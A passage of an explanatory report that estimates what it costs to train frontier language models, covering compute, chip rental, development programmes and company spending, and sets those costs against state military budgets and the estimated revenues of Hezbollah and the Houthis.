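# Who can afford to train frontier language models: nonstate actors and state militaries compared

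## What training a model involves and who the actors are

A language model is a computer program that calculates which words are likely to follow a given piece of text. Chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude run on language models, as do software agents that write code or do research online. A frontier model is one of the most capable at a given date. Developing one from scratch costs hundreds of millions of US dollars, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an assessment by more than 100 independent experts. Many governments spend far more than that on their armed forces every year, but most companies, universities and militant groups never have that much to spend.

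The price of training matters because many people have treated it as a barrier to building powerful models. As long as training is very expensive, few organisations can do it, and governments have only a few developers to regulate. Cottier, Rahman and colleagues (2024), in *The Rising Costs of Training Frontier AI Models*, expected that further growth in costs would leave only the best-funded organisations able to pay. The Washington think tank CNAS also foresaw a possible oligopoly at the frontier, but expected capabilities to spread quickly behind it, because the price of any given level of capability keeps falling. California's legislators wrote a similar financial divide into *California SB 53* (2025, reproduced in the AGORA document archive), which puts the heaviest duties on frontier developers with large revenues in order to spare smaller companies. They added that smaller companies'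 models might one day need legislation too.

### From raw text to a finished model

A language model is a network of simple calculating units arranged in layers. The strength of each connection between units is a number called a parameter, or weight. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), a technical paper from the Chinese company DeepSeek, describes a model with 1.6 trillion parameters. The parameters start out random, and the model produces nonsense. The developer then feeds in training data, chiefly web pages, books, scientific papers and computer code, split into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each point in the text, the program predicts the next token, compares its prediction with the actual one, and adjusts the parameters very slightly to make the correct token more likely. After trillions of tokens, the parameters hold whatever the model has learned about grammar, chemistry or programming.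 They are stored in a set of files, so anyone who copies the files has the model without paying for the training.

This stage is pretraining, the first and usually the largest. The Allen Institute for AI, an American nonprofit, has published an unusually complete record of the whole sequence for a fairly small model, including the data, the code and intermediate versions of the model. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) describes pretraining that began with several trillion tokens of general text, moved to a much smaller selection heavy in mathematics and code, and ended with long documents so that the model could handle long inputs. The result is a base model, which continues a text fluently but does not dependably follow instructions. A user who types in a question may get back a list of similar questions.

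Post-training covers everything the developer does next to make the base model usable. Ettinger and colleagues first trained theirs on worked examples of good answers, then on pairs of better and worse answers. They finished with reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts a problem, a checker scores the attempt, and training strengthens whatever led to a high score. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026), chief science officer of Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, credits reinforcement learning with teaching models to solve science problems, write code and behave as helpful and honest assistants. For V4, DeepSeek instead trained separate specialist models in fields such as mathematics and coding, then trained a single model to imitate them. Training one model on the outputs of another, usually a stronger one, is called distillation.

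Pretraining the Olmo model took about 47 days, and post-training took about nine. According to Epoch AI's *Three issues undermining compute-based AI policies*, pretraining accounted for nearly all training computation when European legislators drafted the EU's AI Act, but developers have since come to rely much more on the later stages. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes post-training as needing only a moderate amount of computing power but a lot of labour.

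Fine-tuning is further training of an existing model on a smaller dataset to change its skills or behaviour. A hospital might fine-tune a general model on radiological images, for example. Developers also use the word for the first step of post-training, which uses much the same method. An outsider who fine-tunes an existing model doesn't have to pay for pretraining, because somebody else already has.

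Outsiders have the most freedom with an open-weight model, meaning one whose trained parameters anyone can download and run. People often call such models open source, but Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) object in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* that most releases leave out the training data and the software that produced the model; Olmo 3 is an exception. They also stress that a company can release a closed model's weights at any time but cannot recall copies that others have already made. DeepSeek released V4 with open weights and judged from reasoning tests that the model trailed the frontier by only a few months. Running or fine-tuning the largest open-weight models still takes substantial computing power and skill, so Tse and colleagues think the danger of misuse at the frontier comes mostly from well-resourced actors.

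### Counting computation

Developers measure the work of training in FLOP. One FLOP is a single arithmetic operation on decimal numbers, such as a multiplication, and a model's training compute is the total number of FLOP that went into it. A common rule of thumb for pretraining is

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens

so a developer who doubles both the model and the data does four times the work. In designs like DeepSeek-V4, where each token passes through only a small part of the network, only the parameters in that part count.

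Compute is easier to measure than capability, and several definitions of the frontier rely on it. Cottier and colleagues counted a model as frontier if it ranked among the top ten by training compute when it was released. SB 53 sets the threshold at 10^26 operations, including any later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning by the developer. But a fixed threshold can stop matching the actual frontier. Kaplan disclosed in December 2026 that most of the Claude models Anthropic released that year, including some that advanced the frontier, fell below 10^26. In *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), a user of the forum LessWrong called this bad news for proposed international agreements that depend on monitoring large computing clusters. Defining the frontier by capability avoids this problem but leaves its boundary somewhat vague.

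### Nonstate actors

A nonstate actor is any person or organisation that is not part of a government. Security writers usually use the term for insurgents or terrorists, but it also includes companies such as Google, so nonstate actors differ enormously in wealth.

The companies that build frontier models are among the richest of these actors. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* lists OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI (now part of SpaceX) and the AI laboratories within Google and Meta among the best-resourced developers. Google and Meta can fund models from the profits of their older businesses, while OpenAI and Anthropic depend on investors and on customers who pay for access.

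Smaller companies, nonprofits, universities and volunteers make up a second, mixed group. It includes the Allen Institute as well as MiniMax and Z.ai, two Chinese developers that listed on the Hong Kong stock exchange in January 2026. Some members operate with very little money. Writing to the US Senate for EleutherAI, Stella Biderman describes it as a nonprofit that independent researchers founded in 2020. Its early work relied on volunteers working in their free time and on donated computing power. In *Why release a large language model*, EleutherAI argued that if volunteers could put together a model like GPT-3, OpenAI's leading model of 2020, then almost anybody could, and keeping such models from well-funded bad actors was futile. This argument is stronger for GPT-3 than for frontier models, which kept advancing while the volunteers worked.

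Nonstate actors also include armed and criminal groups. Criminals already use general-purpose AI in cyberattacks, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*. But this doesn't show that they can train a model, since using one may take only a subscription or a download. Pretraining a large model requires assembling or renting a great deal of specialised hardware and keeping it running for weeks, with engineers available to fix failures.

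### States, and the case of China

Discussions of what "China" can afford often conflate the separately owned funds of the military, the state as a whole and private firms. The yearly budget of China's military, the People's Liberation Army (PLA), must cover soldiers' pay, ships, aircraft and missiles as well as any AI. The Chinese state as a whole commands far more, including tax revenue, state banks, public universities and investment funds that can back chip factories or power stations. Among the private firms, DeepSeek grew out of a hedge fund, and MiniMax and Z.ai have shareholders in Hong Kong.

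A strong model from DeepSeek is not evidence that the PLA has paid for one. A PLA budget large enough to cover a training run also does not show that the PLA has the staff or chips to carry it out. The same caution applies to the United States, where the Pentagon, the federal government and OpenAI have separate budgets.

State and nonstate resources are connected. Tse and colleagues, some of whom work at Z.ai, trace the company to a technology transfer from Tsinghua University, a public institution. A government can also subsidise a firm, buy its services or give it orders. When a developer releases a model's weights openly, as with DeepSeek-V4, the PLA, the Pentagon or a militia can download them for free.

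### Three senses of "afford"

In the narrowest sense, affording a model means paying for the final training run, which produces the released version. Most of the expense is chip time. A developer can rent chips by the hour, or own them and count only electricity and the value the chips lose during the run. Cottier and colleagues estimated costs both ways. An actor that already knew exactly what to run would pay for little beyond this final run. Ettinger and colleagues were close to that position, because their eight-week schedule mostly reflects applying their best recipe, with no time set aside for major new research ideas. They still ran each step of post-training several times with different settings.

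Developers usually spend more on working out how to train a model than on the final training run. A development programme includes everything a developer spends up to and including that run: experiments, data, staff, and unreleased models. In *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, Denain and Wu (2026) found that final runs took less than a quarter of spending on research computing at MiniMax and Z.ai, and only about a tenth at OpenAI. A latecomer could in principle skip much of the exploration by copying what has worked for others. If so, companies behind the frontier should devote a larger share of their spending to final runs. MiniMax did, but Z.ai did not clearly do so, and Denain and Wu concede that three companies are too few to settle the matter.

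Staying at the frontier also requires repeated training runs. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* estimates that training compute for frontier language models grows fivefold a year, so a buyer who can afford only one run may have a frontier model for just a few months.

The remaining sense of "afford" is being able to obtain the chips, electricity and people, which money helps with but does not guarantee. Cottier and colleagues estimate that buying the hardware for a frontier run costs ten to a hundred times as much as the share of the hardware's value that the run uses up. A gigawatt-scale data centre, which draws about as much power as a million American homes, takes around two years to build, according to Epoch AI. A defence ministry that found the funds today would have to wait for its own machines or rent someone else's.

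Those machines are concentrated in few places. The Next Web's *UN's first global AI science panel warns the window to govern…* (2026) reports that two countries account for roughly nine tenths of the compute behind the world's leading AI systems. Ownership is less concentrated. Epoch AI estimates that the best-resourced frontier developers together probably account for less than half of the world's AI compute. A university or a mid-sized company can rent some of the rest, but an armed group under sanctions would struggle to find a provider willing to sign a contract, however much cash it had.

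## What a frontier model costs to develop

### The price of a final training run

The price of a final training run depends on how much computation the run involves, how fast the chips get through it, and what an hour of chip time costs. The computation follows from the rule of thumb of six FLOP per parameter per token. Two of the six come from running the model forwards to predict the next token, because each parameter takes part in one multiplication and one addition. The other four come from working backwards through the network to find out how each parameter should change. A model with 400 billion active parameters, meaning those that each token passes through, and 40 trillion tokens of training data therefore needs

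6 × (4 × 10^11) × (4 × 10^13) ≈ 10^26 FLOP

To turn FLOP into dollars, Denain and Wu use the formula

cost = FLOP ÷ (peak chip speed × utilisation × 3,600) × price of a chip-hour

A chip-hour is one chip working for one hour, or 3,600 seconds. Peak speed is the manufacturer's figure for a chip's FLOP per second. Utilisation is the share of that speed a training run achieves, which is always well below 100% because chips spend part of their time waiting for data from memory or from other chips.

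Denain and Wu take their peak speed, 9.89 × 10^14 FLOP per second, from Nvidia's H800, a Chinese-market version of the widely used H100 chip. At 35% utilisation, one H800 performs about 1.25 × 10^18 FLOP in an hour. A run of 10^26 FLOP takes about 80 million chip-hours and costs about $160 million at $2 per chip-hour. A developer with 50,000 of these chips would finish in 67 days.

Nobody outside a company usually knows its utilisation or the price it pays. Denain and Wu assume 15–35% for pretraining and $1.50–3 an hour, and the answer moves a good deal within those ranges:

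| Utilisation | Chip-hours for 10^26 FLOP | Cost at $1.50 an hour | Cost at $2 an hour | Cost at $3 an hour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 35% | 80 million | $120 million | $160 million | $240 million |
| 25% | 112 million | $170 million | $225 million | $340 million |
| 15% | 187 million | $280 million | $375 million | $560 million |

The most expensive run in the table costs almost five times as much as the cheapest, for the same computation. An inexperienced team will probably end up near the bottom of the table, because high utilisation takes skilled engineering.

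Reinforcement learning costs more per FLOP than pretraining because the model spends much of this stage writing out attempts at problems one token at a time, and chips run far below their peak speed while it does so. Denain and Wu assume utilisation of 5–20% in the body of their article and 1–10% in the appendix, without explaining the difference. If a quarter of the 10^26 FLOP goes into reinforcement learning at 10% utilisation and the rest into pretraining at 35%, the cost at $2 per chip-hour rises from $160 million to about $260 million.

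Lower numerical precision, by contrast, reduces the cost. Chips work faster on 8-bit numbers than on the 16-bit numbers assumed so far, and some developers have learned to train with them. For the one 8-bit model in their sample, Denain and Wu use a peak speed of 1.513 × 10^15 FLOP per second. If utilisation stayed at 35%, the same 10^26 FLOP would take 52 million chip-hours and cost about $105 million, so a total in FLOP is only a rough guide to cost.

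### Estimates for named models

Cottier and colleagues estimated the cost of training models released up to the end of 2023. Their preferred method counts electricity and the hardware's loss of value. By this method, they estimated that training OpenAI's GPT-4 cost $40 million and Google's Gemini Ultra $30 million, making these the two most expensive publicly announced training runs at the time. Across the frontier models they studied, AI chips accounted for 44% of the cost on average, the rest of the servers for 29%, the network linking them for 17%, and electricity for the remaining tenth or so.

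Cottier and colleagues also found that the cost of frontier runs had grown 2.4-fold a year since 2016, with a 90% confidence interval of 2.0 to 2.9. If that trend continued from GPT-4, a frontier run would cost $1 billion by the start of 2027. They cite a faster forecast by Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, that developers would spend close to $1 billion on a single run in 2024.

Epoch AI now estimates that training costs grow 3.5-fold a year. This is consistent with its other trends: if training compute grows fivefold a year and each dollar buys 49% more chip performance each year, spending has to grow about 3.4-fold. The older estimate is probably lower partly because Cottier and colleagues started in 2016 and included other kinds of program, such as the game-playing AlphaZero, while Epoch AI's compute trend follows language models since 2020. Over four years, costs multiply by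 33 at the older rate and by 150 at the newer one.

Epoch AI estimated the cost of training OpenAI's GPT-4.5, released in early 2025, from the size of the cluster and the length of the run. It assumed 40,000 to 100,000 H100 chips, 90 to 165 days, and $1.50–3 per chip-hour. The low figures give a cost of $130 million, and the high ones $1.2 billion. Both extremes are unlikely, because every assumption would have to be wrong in the same direction. The range is wide because outsiders knew little about the run, even with satellite images of the data centre. Amodei's figure of $1 billion is near the top of the range.

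The best-documented cost estimate for a single large run is for Grok 4, which xAI released in July 2025. Epoch AI calculated that training took 246 million H100-hours and cost $490 million. It calculated the cost in two ways, by multiplying the hours by an hourly rental price of $1.90–2.20 and by adding the chips' loss of value to the cost of 310 gigawatt-hours of electricity. Both methods use the same estimate of H100-hours, so an error in that estimate would make both totals wrong. Epoch AI based it on xAI's often vague public statements about Grok 3 and on assumptions about how much the company scaled up for Grok 4.

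Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) acknowledges in a footnote that data on closed frontier models are limited after early 2025. Estimates of the growth trend for 2026 therefore relied heavily on extrapolation until Anthropic published some of its own figures.

### Anthropic's disclosure

If the cost of a leading training run grew 3.5-fold a year from Grok 4's $490 million, it would reach nearly $3 billion by December 2026. But Kaplan disclosed that most of Anthropic's 2026 models were trained with less than 10^26 FLOP. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, added that outsiders generally overestimate what it takes to train Claude and that some models used far less than that figure, according to IT之家's Chinese technology news report *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026). backslashN, citing a clarification McCandlish posted on Twitter, noted that the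 totals include reinforcement learning and other post-training.

At 35% utilisation and $2 an hour, the final run for most of the year's Claude models cost less than $160 million in chip time. Poor utilisation or a lot of reinforcement learning would raise the upper limit to a few hundred million. A model that used 3 × 10^25 FLOP would have cost around $50 million. Cottier and colleagues estimated roughly the same cost for GPT-4, a far weaker model, though their method tends to give lower totals.

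The disclosure showed that at least one careful outsider had guessed too high. Vladimir Nesov, who regularly publishes compute estimates on LessWrong, had guessed that training Anthropic's Opus 4 models took the computing capacity of about 50,000 H100s. In a reply to backslashN, Nesov halved the guess to 25,000.

But "most" refers to the number of models, including small ones, so, as Nesov pointed out, Anthropic's biggest models, the Mythos and Fable series, could still have used more than 10^26 FLOP. Nesov's working guess is 3 × 10^26 FLOP for Fable 5.0 and 1.5 × 10^27 for a still larger model that Anthropic has postponed until January 2027. Under the assumptions that gave $160 million for 10^26, these would cost about $480 million and $2.4 billion, though newer chips should lower both costs. The compute figures are one commenter's guesses, and Nesov had earlier expected the larger model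 to use 6 × 10^27 operations at 8-bit precision. No firmer figures have appeared for the largest runs of 2026, since laboratories usually keep them secret for competitive reasons.

It is also unclear how far the disclosure applies to other companies. McCandlish said Anthropic believes it trains more efficiently than its competitors but can't see their data. If that belief is right, a rival would need more computation for a comparable model, and Epoch AI's estimate for Grok 4 could be accurate even though outsiders' estimates for Claude were too high.

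The cost of training a model can understate the cost of creating it. Nesov suspects that Opus 4.8 was partly distilled from a larger Anthropic model. If so, the figure for its own training compute doesn't account for most of what made it good. An organisation without the larger model could not get the same result for the same money unless it had another model to distil from.

With those qualifications, the disclosure is the strongest available evidence of what recent frontier runs cost, because it comes from the people who ran them. It considerably lowers the estimated price of entry. In 2026, a final run costing in the low hundreds of millions of dollars or less was enough to produce models that advanced the frontier, at least for a company that already knew how to train such models.

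### From a single run to a development programme

Working out how to train a frontier model is expensive. In Denain and Wu's comparison, final training runs accounted for only 9.6% of spending on research computing at OpenAI in 2024, 22.6% at MiniMax and 12.3% at Z.ai.

Epoch AI based its estimate for OpenAI on investor documents from September 2024 that journalists had seen. These listed $3 billion for training compute and $1 billion for research compute, the cost of which was spread over "multiple years". Epoch AI took that to mean two years, so it counted $2 billion for research in 2024, for a total of $5 billion. If OpenAI was spreading the cost over three years, the total would be $6 billion and final runs would make up 8% of it. The reported numbers also included projections for the last quarter of the year.

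Epoch AI estimated that the final training runs of the models OpenAI released between spring 2024 and spring 2025 cost about $480 million in total. GPT-4.5 probably accounts for most of this. For GPT-4o, the company's main model in 2024, the assumed 1–5 × 10^25 FLOP would cost only $16–80 million under the worked example's assumptions. The reasoning models built on it, such as o1, took somewhere between 1% and 30% of their base models' compute in additional training.

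The Chinese figures are better documented because MiniMax and Z.ai had to publish audited accounts when they listed in Hong Kong, and most of their models have published technical details. Denain and Wu took a year of each company's spending on research compute, $141 million at MiniMax and $216 million at Z.ai. They matched it with the models released in a window one quarter later, since companies pay for training some months before a release. They then ran the cost formula 50,000 times with different values for utilisation, chip prices and any unknown FLOP totals. The central results imply that a year's final training runs cost about $32 million in total at MiniMax and $27 million at Z.ai.

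MiniMax's higher share depends heavily on Hailuo 02, a video generator that might have cost anywhere from $5 million to $51 million to train. Without the Hailuo models, the company's share drops to 12.2% (90% interval: 6.4% to 23.5%), close to Z.ai's. That figure is somewhat too low, because Denain and Wu could not also subtract the research that went into Hailuo. Final runs may make up an even smaller share of Z.ai's spending than estimated, because its accounts list fees to outside computing providers but don't separate out what may be substantial spending on research on its own machines.

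These percentages are all shares of spending. Experiments tend to use chips less efficiently than a final run, because jobs fail and machines sit idle while researchers look for the fault. Final runs therefore account for a larger share of the FLOP performed than of the money spent.

The percentages suggest that research compute costs between four and ten times as much as the final run, or $700 million to $1.7 billion for a $160 million run. Cottier and colleagues used a much smaller multiplier in 2024, assuming that all the computation for developing a model came to between 1.2 and 4 times that of the final run. They drew on older projects such as GPT-3 and BLOOM and counted only work towards the model in question, whereas a company's accounts also include research for later models and ideas that lead nowhere. The smaller multiplier may be more accurate for an organisation that wants one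 good model and no successor, provided it can hire people who already know which ideas fail.

Staff are also a major cost. Cottier and colleagues estimated staff costs for GPT-3, GPT-4, Gemini Ultra and OPT-175B, Meta's attempt to reproduce GPT-3. Salaries and company shares made up 29–49% of development costs, compared with 47–64% for hardware and 2–6% for energy. Without the shares, the staff portion fell to 19–33%. These estimates are uncertain. For three of the models, the researchers assumed that a typical listed contributor had spent about a fifth of their working time on the project, and they used a typical pay figure of $330,000 a year for everyone.

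More recent accounts show how spending divides across whole companies. Epoch AI compiled the figures behind this table from the two Chinese prospectuses and from press reports about Anthropic:

| Company and period | Total expenses | Research compute | Compute for serving users | Staff | Other |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, 2025 | $9.7 billion | 42% | 28% | 30% (staff and other combined) | |
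| MiniMax, January–September 2025 | $314 million | 45% | 12% | 15% | 27% |
| Z.ai, January–June 2025 | $312 million | 59% | 3% | 23% | 15% |

Research compute was the largest item at all three companies, although the Anthropic row is based on projections from December 2025 and is less certain than the other two. The two Chinese firms, MiniMax and Z.ai, had sales of $53 million and $27 million over the periods in the table. This was too little to pay for their research compute, so investors covered most of the cost.

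### What the largest developers spend

Anthropic's spending has since risen far above its 2025 level. In *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*, Epoch AI's Josh You (2026) reports that the company spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023. It reportedly spent around $3 billion in the first quarter of 2026 and $6 billion in the second.

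A large part of this money pays for answering customers' questions and running their software agents, so only part of the $10 billion is the cost of building models. The trade magazine R&D World gives a narrower figure of $9.74 billion for research and development in the first half of 2026, more than Merck or Pfizer spent on theirs. A final training run of 10^26 FLOP, at $160 million, would be less than 2% of that.

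According to Epoch AI, Anthropic probably had the equivalent of at least a million H100s at the end of 2025. A million H100s at 35% utilisation would complete 10^26 FLOP in 80 hours. No such run could happen, because the chips are spread across several sites and many are serving customers. But the calculation shows how a company can spend tens of billions of dollars a year on compute while using less than 10^26 FLOP to train most of its models.

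OpenAI spends even more. Its president, Greg Brockman, testified that the company would spend $50 billion on compute in 2026, about three times as much as in 2025. That figure was a plan when he testified, and it includes the compute used to serve users. Nobody has published a recent breakdown showing how much of the $50 billion goes into new models.

Reports about future contracts give larger numbers. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Reports $81 Billion Run-Rate Revenue as of Oct. 31, 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic had signed purchase and lease commitments worth $900.9 billion by November 2026, nearly all for computing. About half is due by the end of 2030. The commitments cover many years of computing capacity, and most of that capacity does not exist yet. Comparing the total with a single year's military budget would greatly overstate a frontier developer's costs.

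### Renting, buying and amortising

Cost estimates for the same run can differ more than tenfold depending on how they account for the chips. The run described earlier takes 80 million chip-hours on 50,000 chips, or about 67 days. Renting the chips at $2 per chip-hour would cost a developer $160 million. If each chip costs $40,000, including its share of the server and network, buying them would cost $2 billion before training starts, but the developer would still own them afterwards.

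An amortised cost counts only the chips' loss of value during the run, which Cottier and colleagues base on how fast newer chips make older ones obsolete. They use the formula

amortised cost ≈ value per chip at the start × (chip-hours ÷ 8,760) × r × ln 10

Here 8,760 is the number of hours in a year, and r is the yearly improvement in chip performance per dollar, measured in powers of ten. Cottier and colleagues set r at 0.14, so a chip loses about 28% of its value in its first year. For the example run, the loss is about $118 million. Electricity adds $8–21 million, at the power draw and prices that Epoch AI assumed for Grok 4. The owner's total is about $130 million, somewhat less than the renter's and a small fraction of the purchase price.

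The loss rises to $143 million if r is 0.17, the value that corresponds to Epoch AI's more recent measurements of chip prices. Faster progress in chips makes owning them more expensive because they lose their value sooner. Adding electricity brings the owner's cost to roughly what the renter pays.

Cottier and colleagues found a wider gap for historical models, with totals based on rental prices about twice as high on average as amortised ones. Rental prices are higher because a cloud company has to cover its buildings, staff and idle machines, and make a profit. List prices also overstate what the biggest developers pay, since those developers own their chips or negotiate private deals. Buying the hardware for GPT-4 cost an estimated $800 million, twenty times the amortised cost of $40 million. This ratio depends on how old the chips are when a run begins and how long the run lasts, since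 a short run uses up little of the chips' value.

An amortised cost assumes that the chips will be used for other work after the training run. That holds for Google, which can use them for its other products. A buyer that trains one model and then leaves the chips idle has spent their full purchase price, minus their resale value. For a newcomer with no chips, the amortised figure is the least useful of the three.

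Even the richest independent developers have usually rented their compute. OpenAI and Anthropic rent most of theirs from companies such as Amazon, Google and Microsoft, and MiniMax rents all the compute it uses for research. The price depends on when the customer rents and for how long they commit. Chip-hour prices rose by about 30% in the first months of 2026, by Epoch AI's estimate, as OpenAI and Anthropic bought up capacity. At $2.60 an hour instead of $2, the example run costs $210 million.

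Buyers who need capacity quickly pay even more. Anthropic's third-quarter bill included $5 billion of short-term capacity at prices well above those in its multi-year contracts, according to the Chinese business news report *Anthropic第三季度算力及基础设施支出达99亿美元，占营收58%* (钛媒体, 2026). Earlier in the year, Anthropic agreed to pay up to $15 billion a year for xAI's Colossus 1 data centre, which has the capacity of about 300,000 H100s, and part of Colossus 2. If the full $15 billion paid for Colossus 1 alone, the price would be $5.70 per H100-hour. The actual price is lower because the deal includes part of Colossus 2, but Epoch AI thought Anthropic might still be paying a large premium. A newcomer who needed a large cluster at short notice could hardly count on paying $2 an hour.

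For whole data centres, the costs of renting and building differ by tens of billions of dollars. OpenAI's capacity grew from 0.6 to 1.9 gigawatts during 2025, and it reportedly spent $16 billion on cloud computing that year. That suggests a rent of about $13 billion per gigawatt per year. A rough estimate for building and equipping a one-gigawatt data centre is $38 billion, or about three years of rent.

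Few organisations pay such a sum in cash. When Anthropic announced a $50 billion plan for American data centres in November 2025, its annualised revenue was below $9 billion. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* traces nearly $50 billion of debt linked to the company's expansion. Lenders were willing to advance several times the company's annual revenue because they expected that revenue to keep growing. An organisation with no product to sell would need another source of funding.

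## Military budgets and the money of nonstate groups set against that cost

### What states spend on their armed forces

The Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI, 2026) estimates that governments spent $2,887 billion on their militaries in 2025. The United States spent $954 billion and China an estimated $336 billion. Spain, a middle power, came fifteenth with $40.2 billion. Iran spent $7.4 billion, Nigeria $2.1 billion and Guyana $248 million. Somalia, whose government is fighting the Islamist group al-Shabaab for control of its territory, spent $199 million.

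SIPRI tries to count everything a state spends on maintaining armed forces, including wages, military pensions, operations, weapons, bases, military research, space activities and aid to other countries' militaries. It also counts paramilitary forces if they have the training and equipment for military operations, but not civil defence or veterans' benefits. However, SIPRI often has to use a government's own categories. *Sources and methods* therefore recommends the figures more for following one country over time than for close comparisons between countries. SIPRI makes no estimate where a government publishes nothing, so North Korea and the United Arab Emirates have no figure for 2025.

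China's official defence budget leaves out a lot of military spending. It was about $246.5 billion for 2025, according to *What Does China Really Spend on its Military?* from the Center for Strategic and International Studies. SIPRI's total of $336 billion also includes the paramilitary People's Armed Police, payments to demobilised and retired soldiers, part of the coast guard's costs, and military research that other parts of the government fund.

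The research item matters most for AI and is the least certain. SIPRI starts from the central government's spending on science and technology and subtracts the share that goes to civilian agencies with published accounts, using information from 2011 to 2014. It then assumes that 90% of the remainder is military. SIPRI describes outside estimates of this research spending as "educated guesswork". If a military research institute trained a large language model, the cost might appear under this item or be missing from the estimate.

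Other estimates of China's total differ. The International Institute for Strategic Studies in London puts it at $341 billion for 2025. The Pentagon suggested in 2025 that true spending was 32–63% above the official budget, or roughly $325–400 billion. The Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank, notes that a figure of $700 billion has circulated in the US Senate. These differences have little effect on whether China's military could afford a training run, since a $160 million run is 0.065% of the official budget and 0.023% of the Senate figure.

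Dollar figures also understate what China gets for its money, because soldiers and Chinese-made weapons cost less than their American equivalents. CSIS cites a study by Taylor Fravel, George Gilboy and Eric Heginbotham that corrected for these price differences and estimated China's 2024 military spending at $471 billion, about 1.4 times the figure at market exchange rates. The correction makes sense for engineers' salaries but less sense for advanced chips, which trade internationally, so the uncorrected figure is the safer one to compare with the cost of a training run.

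### Dividing the price by the budget

The table below compares eight military budgets with three costs: $160 million for a final training run of 10^26 FLOP, $490 million for Grok 4, and $40 billion for a year of operating as a leading AI company. The last figure is roughly four times Anthropic's compute bill for the third quarter of 2026.

| Country | Military budget, 2025 | $160 million run | $490 million run | $40 billion yearly programme |
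|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | $954 billion | 0.017% | 0.05% | 4.2% |
| China | $336 billion | 0.05% | 0.15% | 12% |
| Russia | $190 billion | 0.08% | 0.26% | 21% |
| Spain | $40.2 billion | 0.4% | 1.2% | 100% |
| Iran | $7.4 billion | 2.2% | 6.6% | 5 times the budget |
| Nigeria | $2.1 billion | 7.6% | 23% | 19 times |
| Guyana | $248 million | 65% | 2 times | 161 times |
| Somalia | $199 million | 80% | 2.5 times | 201 times |

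China's military spends $160 million about every four hours. Any of the fifteen largest military spenders could afford a single final training run.

But a military starting from nothing would also have to pay for experiments and failures, which could bring its spending on research compute to between $700 million and $1.7 billion. This would still be only 0.2–0.5% of China's military budget and 2–4% of Spain's. It would be between a third and four-fifths of the military budget of Nigeria, which is fighting an insurgency. In money alone, one frontier model is a modest project compared with a great power's weapons programmes. In 2025 the United States allocated $9.9 billion to its nuclear-armed Columbia-class submarines and $13.9 billion to its Virginia-class submarines.

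The $40 billion column overstates what a military would need, because it includes the compute that serves Anthropic's customers, and a military would have far fewer users. Anthropic's research and development spending, about $19.5 billion a year at the rate of early 2026, is closer to the cost of staying at the frontier. That is about 6% of China's military budget and nearly half of Spain's. Unlike Anthropic, a military would have no customers to help cover the cost.

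A leading AI company's compute bill now exceeds most countries' military budgets. At its latest quarterly rate, Anthropic's would rank just behind Spain's military budget and ahead of Canada's $37.5 billion. The $50 billion that OpenAI planned to spend on compute in 2026 would have ranked eleventh, above Israel's budget. Cloud companies plan to spend even more. In February 2026, Amazon forecast about $200 billion of capital investment for the year, and Google's parent company, Alphabet, forecast $175–185 billion. Together, those two plans exceed China's military budget, even without counting Microsoft and Meta, although Amazon's figure also covers warehouses and other non-AI spending.

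Company spending is also growing much faster than military spending. World military expenditure rose by 2.9% in real terms in 2025, and China's by 7.4%, its largest increase in a decade. Anthropic's quarterly compute bill more than tripled between the first and third quarters of 2026. Governments can also raise spending quickly. The Trump administration has asked Congress for $1.54 trillion in defence spending for fiscal year 2027, up from nearly $1.09 trillion for 2026. But the requested increase alone is larger than China's whole military budget, and very few states could attempt a similar increase.

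### Armed groups

Figures for armed groups are much less reliable than those for states. The groups rarely publish accounts, and people who pay them have reasons to hide it. Many published estimates come from governments that are fighting the groups or trying to cut off their money.

Hezbollah, the Lebanese political party and militia, receives most of its known outside funding from Iran. *Hezbollah's Financing Networks* (Soliman, 2026) cites American estimates of more than $700 million a year. The amount was apparently higher in 2025. L'Orient Today's *OFAC sanctions three Hezbollah financial operatives* reports a US Treasury statement that Iran's Revolutionary Guards had sent over $1 billion since January of that year, mostly through money exchange companies. The New Arab's *US says Iran sent $1 billion to Hezbollah, vows to cut funding* (2025) reports that John Hurley, a senior Treasury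 official, gave Reuters a figure of nearly $1 billion. Both 2025 figures come from the Treasury, which was imposing sanctions on Hezbollah's financiers at the time, so they count as one source. Hezbollah also raises money from drug trafficking, donations and business fronts, but there is no reliable total for this income.

If the Treasury is right, a $160 million training run would take about a sixth of the money from Iran, so Hezbollah could in theory pay for one.

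In October 2024 the UN Panel of Experts on Yemen relayed an estimate from unnamed sources that the Houthis, who govern much of northern Yemen, were collecting about $180 million a month from shipping agencies in return for not attacking their vessels. The panel said it could not verify the estimate, which is probably wrong. At that rate the Houthis would earn $2.2 billion a year, enough for more than a dozen $160 million training runs.

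Specialists quoted in DW's *Are Houthis blackmailing shipping companies for millions?* (2024) doubted that the Houthis collect as much from shipping companies as claimed. Stephen Askins, a lawyer who works on piracy, said most ships still using the route considered themselves safe, so only a handful had a reason to pay. Lars Jensen, who runs a shipping intelligence firm, cited a UN estimate that Somali pirates made at most $413 million in seven years. Mohammed Albasha, a Yemen analyst, compared the claim with the Suez Canal, which took in only $338 million in May 2024 despite controlling the passage. None of them ruled out that some companies pay.

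The Houthis' ordinary revenue is better documented. The Panel of Experts on Yemen calculated that they made about 1.34 trillion Yemeni rials from customs duties, other fees and profits on fuel imports between April 2022 and June 2024. At the exchange rate the panel used in August 2025, that is about $365 million a year, though the rial's value changed considerably over the period. *Final report of the Panel of Experts on Yemen* (2025) names taxes as the group's main source of income and estimates telecommunications revenue at $92 million. It also gives "conservative" estimates of $20 million a month from international calls alone, which are hard to reconcile with the $92 million if that figure covers a full year. The panel had no access to Houthi territory and could not establish official contact with its rulers.

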